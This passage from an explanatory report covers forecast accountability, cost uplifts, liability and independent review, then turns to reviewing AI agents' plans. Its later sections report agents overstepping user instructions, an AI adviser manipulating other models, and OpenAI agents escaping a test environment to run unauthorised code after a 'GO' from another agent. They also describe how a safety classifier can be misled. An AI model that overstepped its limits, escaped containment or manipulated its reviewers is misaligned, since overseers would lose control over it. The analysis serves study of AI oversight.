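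A developer can also choose whether a reward penalises slight overconfidence or slight underconfidence more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a range of rewards that differ in this way but all favour the honest answer. The quadratic score penalises both errors equally. A reward that is harsher on overconfidence would probably suit plan approval better, since an understated risk is usually worse for the approver than an overstated one. However, no such reward guarantees an accurate agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar tasks can all spoil calibration, so developers still have to test it on new cases.

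Neither of the October experiments included an approver who could reject a plan. The household agent acted regardless of the confidence it stated, and ByteDance's researchers had the correct answer to every question. A developer who trained only on the results of approved migrations would have no outcomes for forecasts above 8 percent. It could collect some by running rejected plans in a sandbox, which would avoid the damage that approving plans at random could cause. But no customers use the sandbox copy of the database, so it may never have the outage that was forecast.

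## What happens to proposers whose forecasts prove wrong

A scoring rule fixes the penalty for a wrong forecast in advance. Governments, courts and companies more often wait until a project has gone wrong and then decide whether to hold anyone responsible for the forecast. Few of their methods penalize the forecaster, and there is very little evidence that any of them has made later forecasts more accurate.

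### Cost limits on American weapons

The US Congress passed the Nunn–McCurdy Act in 1982 to restrain the cost of major weapons. The Pentagon has to track each programme's cost per unit, meaning the total cost divided by the number of missiles, ships or aircraft, and compare it with both the current estimate and the original one. These were the limits in early 2024:

| Type of breach | Growth over the current estimate | Growth over the original estimate |
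|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

The Pentagon must notify Congress of a significant breach. After a critical breach, it must cancel the programme unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. In 2006, Congress added the limits on growth over the original estimate because the Pentagon had been updating its estimates, which reset the measured growth to zero.

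Unit cost is an imperfect trigger because it can rise even when every estimate was right. If a missile costs $10 billion to develop and $50 million apiece to build, 100 missiles cost $150 million each. If Congress then orders only 50, each costs $250 million, which is a critical breach.

The largest recent breach involved Sentinel, the missile meant to replace the Minuteman III in American silos. Air Force Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) reports that Sentinel was on course to cost about $160 billion when the Pentagon declared a critical breach in January 2024. That July, the Pentagon certified a modified version to continue. According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*, that version would cost $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than the September 2020 estimate.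 Most of the growth was in the launch facilities and control centres, not the missile. Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* adds that the new figure excludes the warhead, which would cost a further $15.9 billion, and that the Pentagon published no report of its review.

Because of the breach, the Pentagon withdrew the approval that had let Sentinel enter full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. But the restructuring was still under way two years after the breach, according to *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO also found that the Air Force had no risk management plan for the most complex project it had ever undertaken. Defense One (2026) reports that the Air Force disputes GAO's account and expects a new cost estimate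 at the end of 2026.

Taxpayers bear the extra cost, along with any programmes that lose funding to Sentinel. The Act contains no penalty for the officials who produced the 2020 estimate. The Pentagon can replace the original estimate once it has certified a programme, so later growth is measured from the higher figure.

Cancellation is rare. In 2011 GAO counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes since 1997, and only a handful of those programmes were cancelled as a result. The best evidence on forecasts comes from a 2014 study of the effect of acquisition policy on cost growth, by David McNicol and Linda Wu of the Institute for Defense Analyses. They found that costs grew much more in programmes approved when budgets were tight, while changes in policy made little detectable difference. Tougher competition for money could have this effect through either selection or lowballing, as with American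 transit grants.

### Suing a contractor for a low bid

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Nyle Hooper, a former Lockheed Martin employee, sued the company under this law over a contract to automate the rocket-launching ranges at Vandenberg and Cape Canaveral.

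Lockheed bid $432 million, according to the law firm Wiley's *Jury Reaches Verdict* (2014). The contract reimbursed the company's costs, and its final value was $883 million. One of the estimators testified that he "was simply asked to change the costs" after the Air Force rejected a first bid as too high, Courthouse News reported. He called the inputs to the final bid "bad, bad guesses". But he also said the estimates were not "false", according to a summary published by JD Supra.

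A trial judge dismissed the claim for lack of evidence that Lockheed had intended to deceive. The Ninth Circuit revived it in *Hooper v. Lockheed Martin Corp* (2012), holding that a false estimate, including a bid that differs from what the contractor actually intends to charge, can create liability under the False Claims Act. In March 2014 a jury found for Lockheed. *Victory for Lockheed Martin in Qui Tam Jury Trial* (2014), by Crowell & Moring, which represented Lockheed, puts the claim at roughly $450 million before tripling, so the company could have owed about $1.35 billion if it had lost.

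Juries don't explain their verdicts, but two facts may have made it harder to argue that the low figure misled the Air Force. Cost ranked fifth among the six award criteria, according to Law360's *Going Low* (2012). Consultants had also warned the Air Force that Lockheed was overstating savings and understating risk, according to TZ Legal – Fraud Fighters' *Underbidding By Government Contractors Can Give Rise To Whistleblower Lawsuits* (2013).

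The case shows that this device is hard to use. An insider had to come forward, the suit took almost nine years, and the jury had to decide what the company knew when it bid. The Act covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as lies, but a bidder that sincerely believes its bad guesses is not liable. No study seems to have measured whether the 2012 ruling made bids more realistic.

### The Clem7 traffic forecast

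Investors in a Brisbane road tunnel had more success. In 2006 RiverCity Motorway raised money from the public to build and run the Clem7, a toll tunnel under the Brisbane River. Its offer document included a forecast by the engineering firm AECOM that traffic would grow to around 100,000 vehicles a day. The tunnel opened in March 2010 and carried fewer than 30,000. Within a year the company was in receivership.

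The investors and the receivers sued AECOM, which agreed in 2015 to pay about 280 million Australian dollars. Roughly 121 million of that went to investors in a class action. The parties settled before judgment, so no court ruled on whether the forecast had been misleading.

The legal test was easier to meet than the one in Hooper's case. In Australia, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the person or company making it lacked reasonable grounds for it. The investors therefore didn't need to show that AECOM disbelieved its own forecast, only that the work behind it was not good enough. The test also covers a forecaster that would have expected a worse result if it had checked.

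In *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009), Robert Bain found that traffic on 104 toll roads averaged 23 percent below forecast, whereas the roads in Flyvbjerg's sample carried slightly more traffic than forecast. The winner's curse probably contributes to the shortfall, because the contract tends to go to the bidder that expects the most traffic. Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasts became more accurate after AECOM paid. A consultant facing lawsuits over its forecasts can make better ones, but it can also charge more, add disclaimers or turn the work down.

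### Audits after completion

Audits after completion give a fairer picture of a forecaster's record than lawsuits do, because audits can cover every project, while lawsuits follow only the worst failures. French law has required such audits for large transport projects since 1982. England's national roads agency compares major schemes with their forecasts about one year and five years after they open.

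These audits impose no penalty, and they are useful only if someone uses the results. In France, the body responsible for the project writes the evaluation itself, which gives it another chance to present its own forecast favourably. No study seems to have measured whether the audits improved either country's forecasts.

Some evidence comes from companies that audit their own investments. Myers, Gordon and Hamer (1991) found in *Postauditing Capital Assets and Firm Performance* that firms adopting sophisticated audits later performed better than comparable firms. Gordon and Smith reported in 1992 that the benefit depended on how much more a firm's managers knew than its head office. That is encouraging for plan approval, where the proposer usually knows more than the approver. However, both studies measured financial performance, not forecast accuracy, and well-run firms may simply be more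 likely to adopt audits.

### Past performance and new contracts

A buyer can also punish a bad forecast by giving the next contract to someone else, without having to prove that the forecast was deliberately wrong. US federal agencies have had to consider past performance in most large competitive awards since the 1990s, and they rate contractors on factors such as quality, schedule and cost control.

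The threat of a poor rating has often been weak in practice. GAO found in 2009 that agencies had completed fewer than a third of the required past-performance ratings, and that officials seldom relied on the ratings they had. In the competition that Lockheed won, past performance ranked last of the six criteria.

Scoring contractors on past performance can work when the buyer takes the scores seriously. Decarolis, Pacini and Spagnolo studied an Italian utility that announced it would score its contractors and use the scores in future awards. Compliance with the standards its inspectors checked rose from about 25 percent to about 80 percent, without a clear rise in prices. The inspectors checked safety and quality on site, though, and no comparable study of forecasts seems to exist. A record of accurate forecasts would also take longer to build than a record of compliance, because each contract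 yields only one final cost.

### Why penalties often miss the forecaster

Results often arrive after the forecaster has left. If a fifth of officials change jobs each year, only about 11 percent are still in the same job after ten years, when a railway might open. A penalty that applied only to those who stayed would have to be about nine times as large as an immediate one to deter equally well, even if every wrong forecast were discovered.

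Changes in scope make it hard to tell how wrong a forecast was. Sentinel's $140.9 billion price is for a modified programme, so the 81 percent increase includes both errors in the 2020 estimate and the effects of later decisions. A proposer can nearly always blame an overrun on some change in scope.

Cancelling a project as a penalty for exceeding its forecast often costs more than finishing it. The approver compares the remaining cost with the full benefit, as in the earlier case of an agent that asks for more budget halfway through. The Pentagon judged Sentinel too important to cancel, and may well have been right. But if everyone expects that judgement, the threat of cancellation won't deter low estimates for the most important weapons.

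Harsher penalties don't solve this, because a bad result is weak evidence of a dishonest forecast. Imagine two agents that each forecast an 8 percent risk of an outage for their migrations. One is honest, and the other believes the risk is 10 percent. If an outage follows and the approver had no reason to suspect either agent beforehand, the probability that it came from the dishonest one is:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08) ≈ 56 percent

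An approver that dismissed an agent after every outage would be punishing the honest one almost as often.

Honest proposers would avoid risk if they were punished whenever a forecast proved wrong. A new database design that costs 6,000 dollars and has a 30 percent chance of saving 50,000 is worth 9,000 dollars on average. A manager who loses their job whenever a project fails will never propose it, even with an honest forecast. Flyvbjerg has suggested professional and even criminal penalties for planners who deceive. Those penalties make sense where someone can prove the deception, as with the planner's orders to redo a passenger forecast. If they applied to every large error, they would mostly discourage difficult projects.

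### Shavell's comparison of approval and liability

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Regulation controls an activity before harm occurs, for instance by requiring a permit, while liability makes the injurer pay afterwards. Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on four things:

- Liability is better if the injurer knows more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it, because the injurer then has reason to use that knowledge.
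- Regulation is better if the injurer couldn't pay for the harm.
- It is also better if the injurer might escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace its cause.
- Liability usually costs less to administer, since courts deal only with cases where harm occurred.

The database migration illustrates the first two. A rehearsal on a copy of the data costs 1,000 dollars and cuts the risk of a 50,000 dollar outage from 10 percent to 5. That saves 2,500 dollars on average, so a contractor liable for the whole loss would pay for the rehearsal. An approver who required a rehearsal for every migration would waste money on small databases, because when an outage costs only 5,000 dollars, the rehearsal saves just 250 on average. The contractor may know which kind of database it is dealing with when the approver does not.

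Now suppose the contractor has only 10,000 dollars. It can't lose more than that, so the rehearsal is worth only 500 dollars to it and it won't bother. It would need at least 20,000 dollars in assets before liability gave it sufficient reason. The limit also affects which plans it favours. A contractor that received the full benefit of the original migration would see a gain where everyone together has an average loss of 1,000 dollars:

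10,000 − 6,000 − (0.10 × 10,000) = +3,000 dollars

RiverCity Motorway had the same limit. Its main asset was the tunnel, so investors who wanted their money back had to sue the consultant.

Shavell concluded that society often needs both regulation and liability, because regulators have incomplete information and injurers can't always pay for the harm they cause. In a companion paper the same year, he showed mathematically that a regulator should set a lower safety standard when liability also applies than when regulation is used alone. The standard guards against injurers who can't pay or might escape liability, while liability encourages the others to take extra care where the risk is unusually high.

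### An agent that owns nothing

An AI agent is the extreme case of an injurer who can't pay damages. It has no assets, and the copy that wrote the forecast may stop running when the session ends. This strengthens the case for requiring approval beforehand, by Shavell's reasoning. But the agent often knows more about the risk than the approver does, which is when liability would have been most useful.

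One substitute for a fine is a penalty in training, which changes how later copies of the agent behave even if nobody can find the copy that gave the bad forecast. That copy never experiences the penalty, so the penalty doesn't deter an agent the way a fine deters a contractor. The developer also has to learn the outcome in time to correct the model. If corrupted records come to light eight months after a migration, the developer may already have replaced the model. It can still use the case to train the successor, provided that somebody reported the fault and kept the original forecast.

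A company can also give an agent narrower permissions after a bad record. This limits the damage whether or not the agent responds to incentives, but small records are misleading. Take a rule that withdraws an agent's freedom to migrate databases if 3 or more of its last 20 migrations caused outages:

| True risk per migration | Chance of losing the permission |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 8% | 21% |
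| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 79% |

The rule catches most very risky agents and spares most safe ones, but it barely distinguishes 8 percent from 10 percent. Pooling records from many users would help a lot. When a new model version is released, the company must decide whether the old record still applies. If it doesn't, a developer could clear a bad record by releasing an update.

### Liability for developers and operators

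The remaining substitute is to make a person or company pay for the agent's mistakes. The main candidates are the developer that trained the model and the operator that deploys it.

American courts could already hold a developer liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, Lawfare explains, a developer must pay for some harms even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, activities already subject to strict liability. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harms. The bill states that an AI model cannot own property or bear responsibility, and it would bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted on its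 own.

Strict liability has an advantage for forecasts because a victim doesn't have to show what the developer should have done differently. Negligence requires the victim to show this, which may be as hard as showing what Lockheed knew. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, proposes a middle course between the two. If a model does something that would be close to an intentional crime or wrong if a person did it, or that clearly falls short of the safety people can expect, the case should reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

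Under strict liability, a developer that pays for all the harm but captures only part of the benefit may drop a worthwhile system, just as the manager above drops the risky database design. This supports the usual objection that strict liability would hold back innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues against that objection on the grounds that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building. This argument overlooks the share of the benefit that goes to others.

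Several proposals in Congress would extend liability. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is one of the broadest. The announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), listed civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but did not mention liability. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Maloy is its only Republican backer.

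Liability to third parties would fill a gap in plan approval. If an agent's migration exposes customers' records, the harm falls on people who never saw the plan or agreed to its risks, and the company that approved it may have cared more about its own costs. The company isn't a third party in the ordinary sense, and it accepted the plan, so its claim against the developer would probably depend on their contract. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the proposed act would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. It would also treat an operator as a developer if the operator substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

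Other members of Congress also favor more liability for AI developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would lower the legal hurdles for third parties with claims against an AI developer. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* covers calls by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

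The developer is the better party to hold liable for errors in an agent's forecasts, because it chooses the training rewards and can compare forecasts with results across thousands of users. But if the developer always paid in full, operators would have little reason to read the plans they approve. Splitting the loss would give both some reason to take care. For instance, an operator that approved a plan with a stated 10 percent risk of an outage might bear the loss if one occurred, while the developer would pay if its agents' outages were far more frequent than forecast.

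### Insurance and deposits

Liability works only if the liable party can pay, and small operators often can't. In construction, buyers protect themselves with a *performance bond*, a promise by an insurer or bank to cover the loss if the contractor fails to finish. The insurer or bank then has a reason to check the contractor before the work begins.

Something similar exists for AI on a small scale. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95 percent to 85 percent could trigger a payment. The payment is tied to a measured forecast, but that forecast is of the tool's general accuracy and comes from the insurer's assessment, not from an agent describing its own plan. Other insurers have sought to exclude AI from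 their ordinary liability policies.

No scheme in use appears to require a deposit against an agent's forecast for a particular plan. Such a deposit need not cost much if the harm would show up quickly. If the operator's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, holding 50,000 dollars for one week against an outage costs about 96 dollars. If the harm might take five years to appear, as with leaked records or polluted groundwater, holding the same deposit for that long costs 25,000 dollars, more than most such plans are worth.

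## Checking or replacing the proposer's forecast before approval

An approver that can't reliably punish a proposer for bad forecasts can try to depend on them less. It can correct the proposer's figures using the record of similar plans, or get figures from someone who gains nothing from approval. Governments have done both for decades, mainly for cost estimates, and developers of AI agents have begun to do something similar, mainly for estimates of the risk of harm.

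### Reference class forecasting

People who forecast a project usually add up its parts and allow something for the problems they can think of. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that such forecasts come out too low because they neglect how similar projects turned out. *Reference class forecasting* starts from those results. A *reference class* is a set of completed, comparable plans, and the method uses it as follows:

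1. Choose finished projects of the same type as the new one.
2. Compare the actual cost of each with its estimate at the stage the new project has now reached, and put the overruns in order of size.
3. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate by the percentage that only this share of past projects exceeded. The increase is the *uplift*.

The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, sorting schemes into groups with similar risks of overrun. It later paid a consultancy, Oxford Global Projects, to collect more data. The resulting report, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), compared actual costs with estimates that contained no allowance for risk. Half of the 355 rail projects exceeded the estimate in their final business case by 19 percent or less, and 80 percent exceeded it by 60 percent or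 less. An approver considering a railway estimated at £1 billion would therefore budget £1.19 billion if it accepted an even chance of an overrun, and £1.6 billion if it accepted a one-in-five chance.

An approver that wants to compare costs with benefits needs the average overrun, which was 30 percent for rail. The uplifts in the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) are averages of this kind:

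| Type of project | First business case | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and terminals | 70% | 48% | 44% |
| IT | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| Trains and other vehicles | 61% | 38% | 35% |
| Land and property | 33% | 14% | 0% |

The Department for Transport has since issued a newer edition, so its current figures may differ.

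Half of the 5,303 projects in the IT row cost no more than their final estimate, but the average overrun was 42 percent because a minority cost far more than estimated. An approver who accepted an even chance of an overrun would therefore add nothing to an IT estimate. The averages also leave out the most extreme 5 percent of projects at each end, so they understate the effect of the worst overruns.

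The figures for early stages deserve less trust than those for the last stage. For six of the seven project types, the uplift that gives 80 percent certainty is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the first business case than at the full one. Separate samples of roads, tunnels and IT systems would not produce the same number, so the consultants seem to have applied the same adjustment to all six.

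The method also works only for results that somebody has recorded. Oxford Global Projects found data on operating costs for just 74 transport projects, and two tables in its report give contradictory average overruns for roads, 70 percent and 23 percent. The department judged these results too uncertain to use and recommends no uplift for operating costs. Nobody has a comparable collection of pollution forecasts or of accidental file deletions by AI agents.

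### Which projects count as comparable

The choice of reference class can affect the forecast more than the calculation that follows. A British tunnel gets a cost uplift of 28 percent at the full business case, based on 117 bridges and tunnels around the world. The six British projects in that sample overran by 60 percent on average. For a tunnel estimated at £1 billion, the two classes give forecasts £320 million apart. Oxford Global Projects recommends the international class because it considers a sample of fewer than 20 projects too small and found no statistically significant difference between British projects and the rest. But with only six British projects, even a large difference could easily have gone undetected.

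Promoters also have a stake in how a project is classified, because a new station gets an uplift of 44 percent as a building but 30 percent as part of a railway. The department expects promoters to divide mixed projects into their parts, but there is still room to argue about where one part ends. It also accepts a lower uplift if the promoter can show, for instance, that independent experts have verified the estimate. A careless promoter has as much reason to claim this as a careful one, so the department keeps the final decision.

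A more basic objection appears in the *Transport Appraisal Review*, in which a panel of experts examined the British guidance. The panel considers estimates of optimism bias to be "of little value" unless they differ from project to project, according to things like the geology and the permissions required. Suppose two railways would each bring benefits of £1.5 billion:

| | Railway A | Railway B |
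|---|---|---|
| Promoter's cost forecast | £1.1 billion | £0.9 billion |
| Forecast with a 30% uplift | £1.43 billion | £1.17 billion |
| Actual cost | £1.2 billion | £1.6 billion |

Railway B still looks better after the uplift, although it loses money and railway A doesn't. The uplift corrects the average forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the promoter that understated its cost most still wins. Flyvbjerg made a related point in 2005, arguing that errors vary far too much between projects for inaccurate forecasts to still identify the best ones.

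"Of little value" seems too harsh. Knowing that such railways cost 30 percent more than forecast on average is very useful to an approver deciding on one railway at a time. The uplift is much less useful for choosing between railways. For that, the approver needs details about each one, and the department requires a separate risk assessment of every scheme above £5 million. Oxford Global Projects found that combining the two kinds of evidence gives the most accurate forecasts.

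### Proposers that allow for the uplift

A proposer that knows the uplift can lower its forecast to cancel it. In the database migration from earlier sections, the true cost is 6,000 dollars, but with the outage risk stated correctly, the approver accepts at most 5,000. If the approver adds 20 percent to every forecast, the agent can get approval by forecasting about 4,170. The migration then overruns its forecast by 44 percent. Once that overrun enters the records, the next uplift will be higher, which starts the same spiral as discounting every forecast.

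An approver can avoid the spiral by using what similar past projects cost rather than how far they overran their forecasts. If similar migrations cost 6,000 dollars, the approver can use that number whatever the agent forecasts. The agent could still describe a large job as a small one, but a description is easier to check than a prediction. However, this method ignores everything the agent knows about the current job.

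Some evidence suggests that reference classes improve forecasts. Oxford Global Projects, which sells this kind of forecast, cites a study of 420 Turkish buildings in which the method made cost forecasts more accurate, especially early on. The department cites a study of 56 projects in which it beat two standard techniques. But studies of past projects can't show how proposers react to the method, because those proposers didn't know that anyone would adjust their figures. Two small British studies found that the method made wind farms more likely to finish within budget, but raising any budget has that effect.

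The consultancy's British data don't settle whether estimates improved after 2004. They combine projects from before and after the change, and most of the 202 British roads in the sample probably came from the earlier study.

### Norway's second estimate

Norway requires outside consultants to re-estimate a project's cost before parliament funds it. The government introduced this rule in 2000 after a series of scandals over large public projects. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) describes the process. The Ministry of Finance picks the consultants through a competition and excludes any who have worked on the project. The chosen consultants review the documents and produce two figures, a cost that the project has a 50 percent chance of staying within and a higher one with an 85 percent chance.

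Parliament usually sets the budget slightly below the higher figure. The agency that builds the road gets only the lower figure and needs its ministry's permission to spend more. This deals with the padding problem described earlier, because the agency can't treat the reserve as its own money.

Odeck and colleagues compared road projects of at least roughly the size that the rule covers, before and after it took effect:

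| | Before (18 projects) | After (22 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost relative to budget | 13% above | 11% below |
| Projects over budget | 72% | 27% |

Small roads, which have no external review, overran by 11 percent on average in both periods. That makes it more likely that the reviews caused the improvement. However, the samples are small, and the roads administration had also begun estimating cost ranges in the mid-1990s. Odeck and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a review may have discouraged agencies from understating costs. They also found the consultants' estimates more accurate than the agency's.

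They conclude that the agency now systematically overestimates costs. The comparison doesn't support this very well, because a budget meant to suffice 85 percent of the time should usually exceed the cost. If the budgets had been right, about three of the 22 projects would have overrun. Six did, and at least that many would overrun by chance about one time in ten, so the budgets may even have been a little low.

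Later results for all kinds of state projects point the same way. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, found that about a quarter of 96 projects exceeded their budgets. In a presentation using nearly the same data, Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, put 74 percent of projects below budget and 41 percent below the agency's lower target. Perfect forecasts would give 85 and 50 percent. Some of the first gap is deliberate, since parliament trims the budget, but the estimates seem to have remained slightly optimistic. They are still far better than the record in most countries. (The Ministry of Finance, which runs the reviews, also funds the research programme behind these figures.)

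*Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, which compares Norway with Sweden, raises the objection that Norway avoids overruns largely by increasing its budgets. This matters little for plan approval, because Parliament can make a better decision about a road if the price it sees is close to the price it will pay, even if the road gets no cheaper. But the comparison also found that both countries still approve projects with low benefits relative to their costs, and a good forecast helps only if the approver is willing to reject such projects.

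The timing is a more serious weakness, because the consultants compare their estimate with the agency's at the end of planning, when much of the cost growth may already have happened. Most of it had in the twelve extreme Norwegian projects described earlier. Norway therefore added an earlier review in 2005, before the cabinet decides to start detailed planning. Seven groups of advisers now share the work, according to the Concept Research Programme, which studies the scheme. They depend on the Ministry of Finance for future contracts, so they have little reason to please the agency that wants the road.

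### The Pentagon's cost office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation in 2009, building on an older group, and the Senate confirms its director. The office makes independent cost estimates for major weapons programmes, which the Pentagon's leaders can compare with those of the service that wants the weapon.

The Sentinel missile shows that an independent estimate can be clearly closer than the proposer's and still much too low. In 2016 the Air Force expected Sentinel to cost about $62 billion, while the independent office expected about $85 billion. The restructured programme is now estimated to cost $140.9 billion, though these figures use different price levels and the programme has changed.

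Using independent estimators removed the motive to understate Sentinel's cost, but they still lacked knowledge that nobody had. The United States had not developed a new land-based intercontinental missile since the 1980s, so they had few recent programmes to compare Sentinel with.

### A track record for an agent

A company can build a reference class for an AI agent much faster than a ministry can build one for tunnels. Within days, it could have the agent carry out 30 migrations on copies of old databases. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for a useful reference class, which is probably right for forecasting costs. For coding tasks, as mentioned earlier, an agent's past success rate already predicts success better than the agent's own forecast does.

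Thirty cases are much less useful for estimating the risk of rare harms. If 3 of 30 migrations caused an outage, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. Pooling records with other companies would narrow the range but, as with the British tunnel, their databases may not be comparable.

### Reviewers that don't hear the agent's case

A second model can review the plan itself, looking for bugs, as in the experiment described earlier, or estimating cost and risk from the same files the agent used. But the agent also writes the explanation of its plan, and a good explanation can persuade a reviewer that a bad plan is safe.

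Anthropic dealt with this in Claude Code by hiding the agent's explanation from the auto-mode classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Otherwise the agent's explanation could lead to a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, mainly because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

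The company also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the material the agent had read made the classifier perform worse on a set of real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions. With only the commands as input, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overstepping. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite their history.

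Because so much is hidden from the classifier, it can't tell whether an agent looked up a job or invented it if the agent cancels one the user never named. It would also struggle to notice that the agent has mistaken a live database for a test copy if the evidence is in a file the classifier can't see. It reviews commands rather than forecasts, since switching in and out of plan mode doesn't require its approval. A reviewer of plans would need to see more, and could be given the files and the list of steps but not the agent's forecast or its arguments for going ahead.

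### Knowing better and following bad advice

Recent experiments suggest that hiding the proposer's arguments matters even when the reviewer can judge the plan. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 tasks of three kinds. The models had to find a safe download among infected websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose which of four code changes fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, knew the right answer and gave advice at every step, with instructions either to help or to mislead.

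Without advice, the models solved between 67 and 74 percent of the tasks on average. Good advice raised this by about 20 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by about 41. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75 points lower on the web task when the adviser misled it.

The models could tell good advice from bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the average rating was −0.47 for bad advice and +0.54 for good. But in the ordinary version of the task, which didn't ask for a rating, the models often followed the bad advice. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, perhaps a by-product of training models to satisfy users.

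They also describe a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and communicated through a shared message board. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but when another wrote "GO" on the board, the first agent took this as approval and ran the unauthorised code.

A warning that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points on average, but less than one point in the code task. A more elaborate method recovered 36. The model answers three questions in separate conversations: what the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do by itself. Only the first conversation contains the advice. A formula then determines whose action to take by comparing the model's usual success rate with its trust in the adviser, which rises or falls with each rating.

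Robinson and colleagues say that their method largely retains the benefit of good advice, but their results show otherwise. It cost 17 of the 20 points that good advice had added. In the tasks with a single decision, the formula explains why. Trust starts at 0.5, and after advice with a positive rating v it becomes:

0.5 + v²/4

A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time follows the advice only if trust exceeds 0.7, which requires a rating of about 0.9. The typical rating for good advice was 0.54, which gives a trust of 0.57. So the method works mostly by ignoring the adviser, and performance stays close to what it was without advice.

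This is a reasonable tradeoff when choosing between used-car listings, because the model has all the information it needs. It is a worse one for an approver of plans, because the agent may have found a real reason why the migration is safer than it looks. The approver would probably do better to have the reviewer write down its own estimate before reading the agent's evidence. The approver could then see any large change in the estimate and ask which fact caused it.

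### Forecasting harm with a separate system

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues, proposes a reviewer designed only to predict harm. The reviewer keeps many theories of how the world works, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. Before an agent acts, the reviewer estimates the chance of harm under each theory and blocks the action if a cautious summary of these estimates exceeds a limit.

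Suppose there are three theories about the database in the migration:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of an outage if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database stands alone | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| One other service uses it | 15% | 25% | 3.75% |
| Many other services use it | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The products add up to an average risk of 7.35 percent, so the plan would pass a limit of 8 percent. But if another service does use the database, the true risk is at least 25 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore pick the theory with the largest product and use the risk it predicts. Here that is the second theory, which predicts a risk of 25 percent, far above the limit.

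They prove that this figure is at least as high as the true risk once there is enough evidence to make the true theory the most probable. The chosen theory's probability multiplied by its predicted risk is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the chosen theory is no more probable than the true one, its predicted risk can't be lower. The proof assumes the evidence consists of independent observations of the same kind. For other evidence, they derive a more cautious rule that takes the highest risk among all theories that remain plausible.

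In the example, the guarantee would hold if the database stands alone. It would not hold if many services use the database, because the theory that they do has a probability of only 5 percent so far and puts the risk at 40 percent. The true theory also has to be among those the system considers, and someone has to define which outcomes count as harm. A real system could only approximate the calculation. Using the cautious 25 percent figure would also block many migrations of databases that do stand alone.

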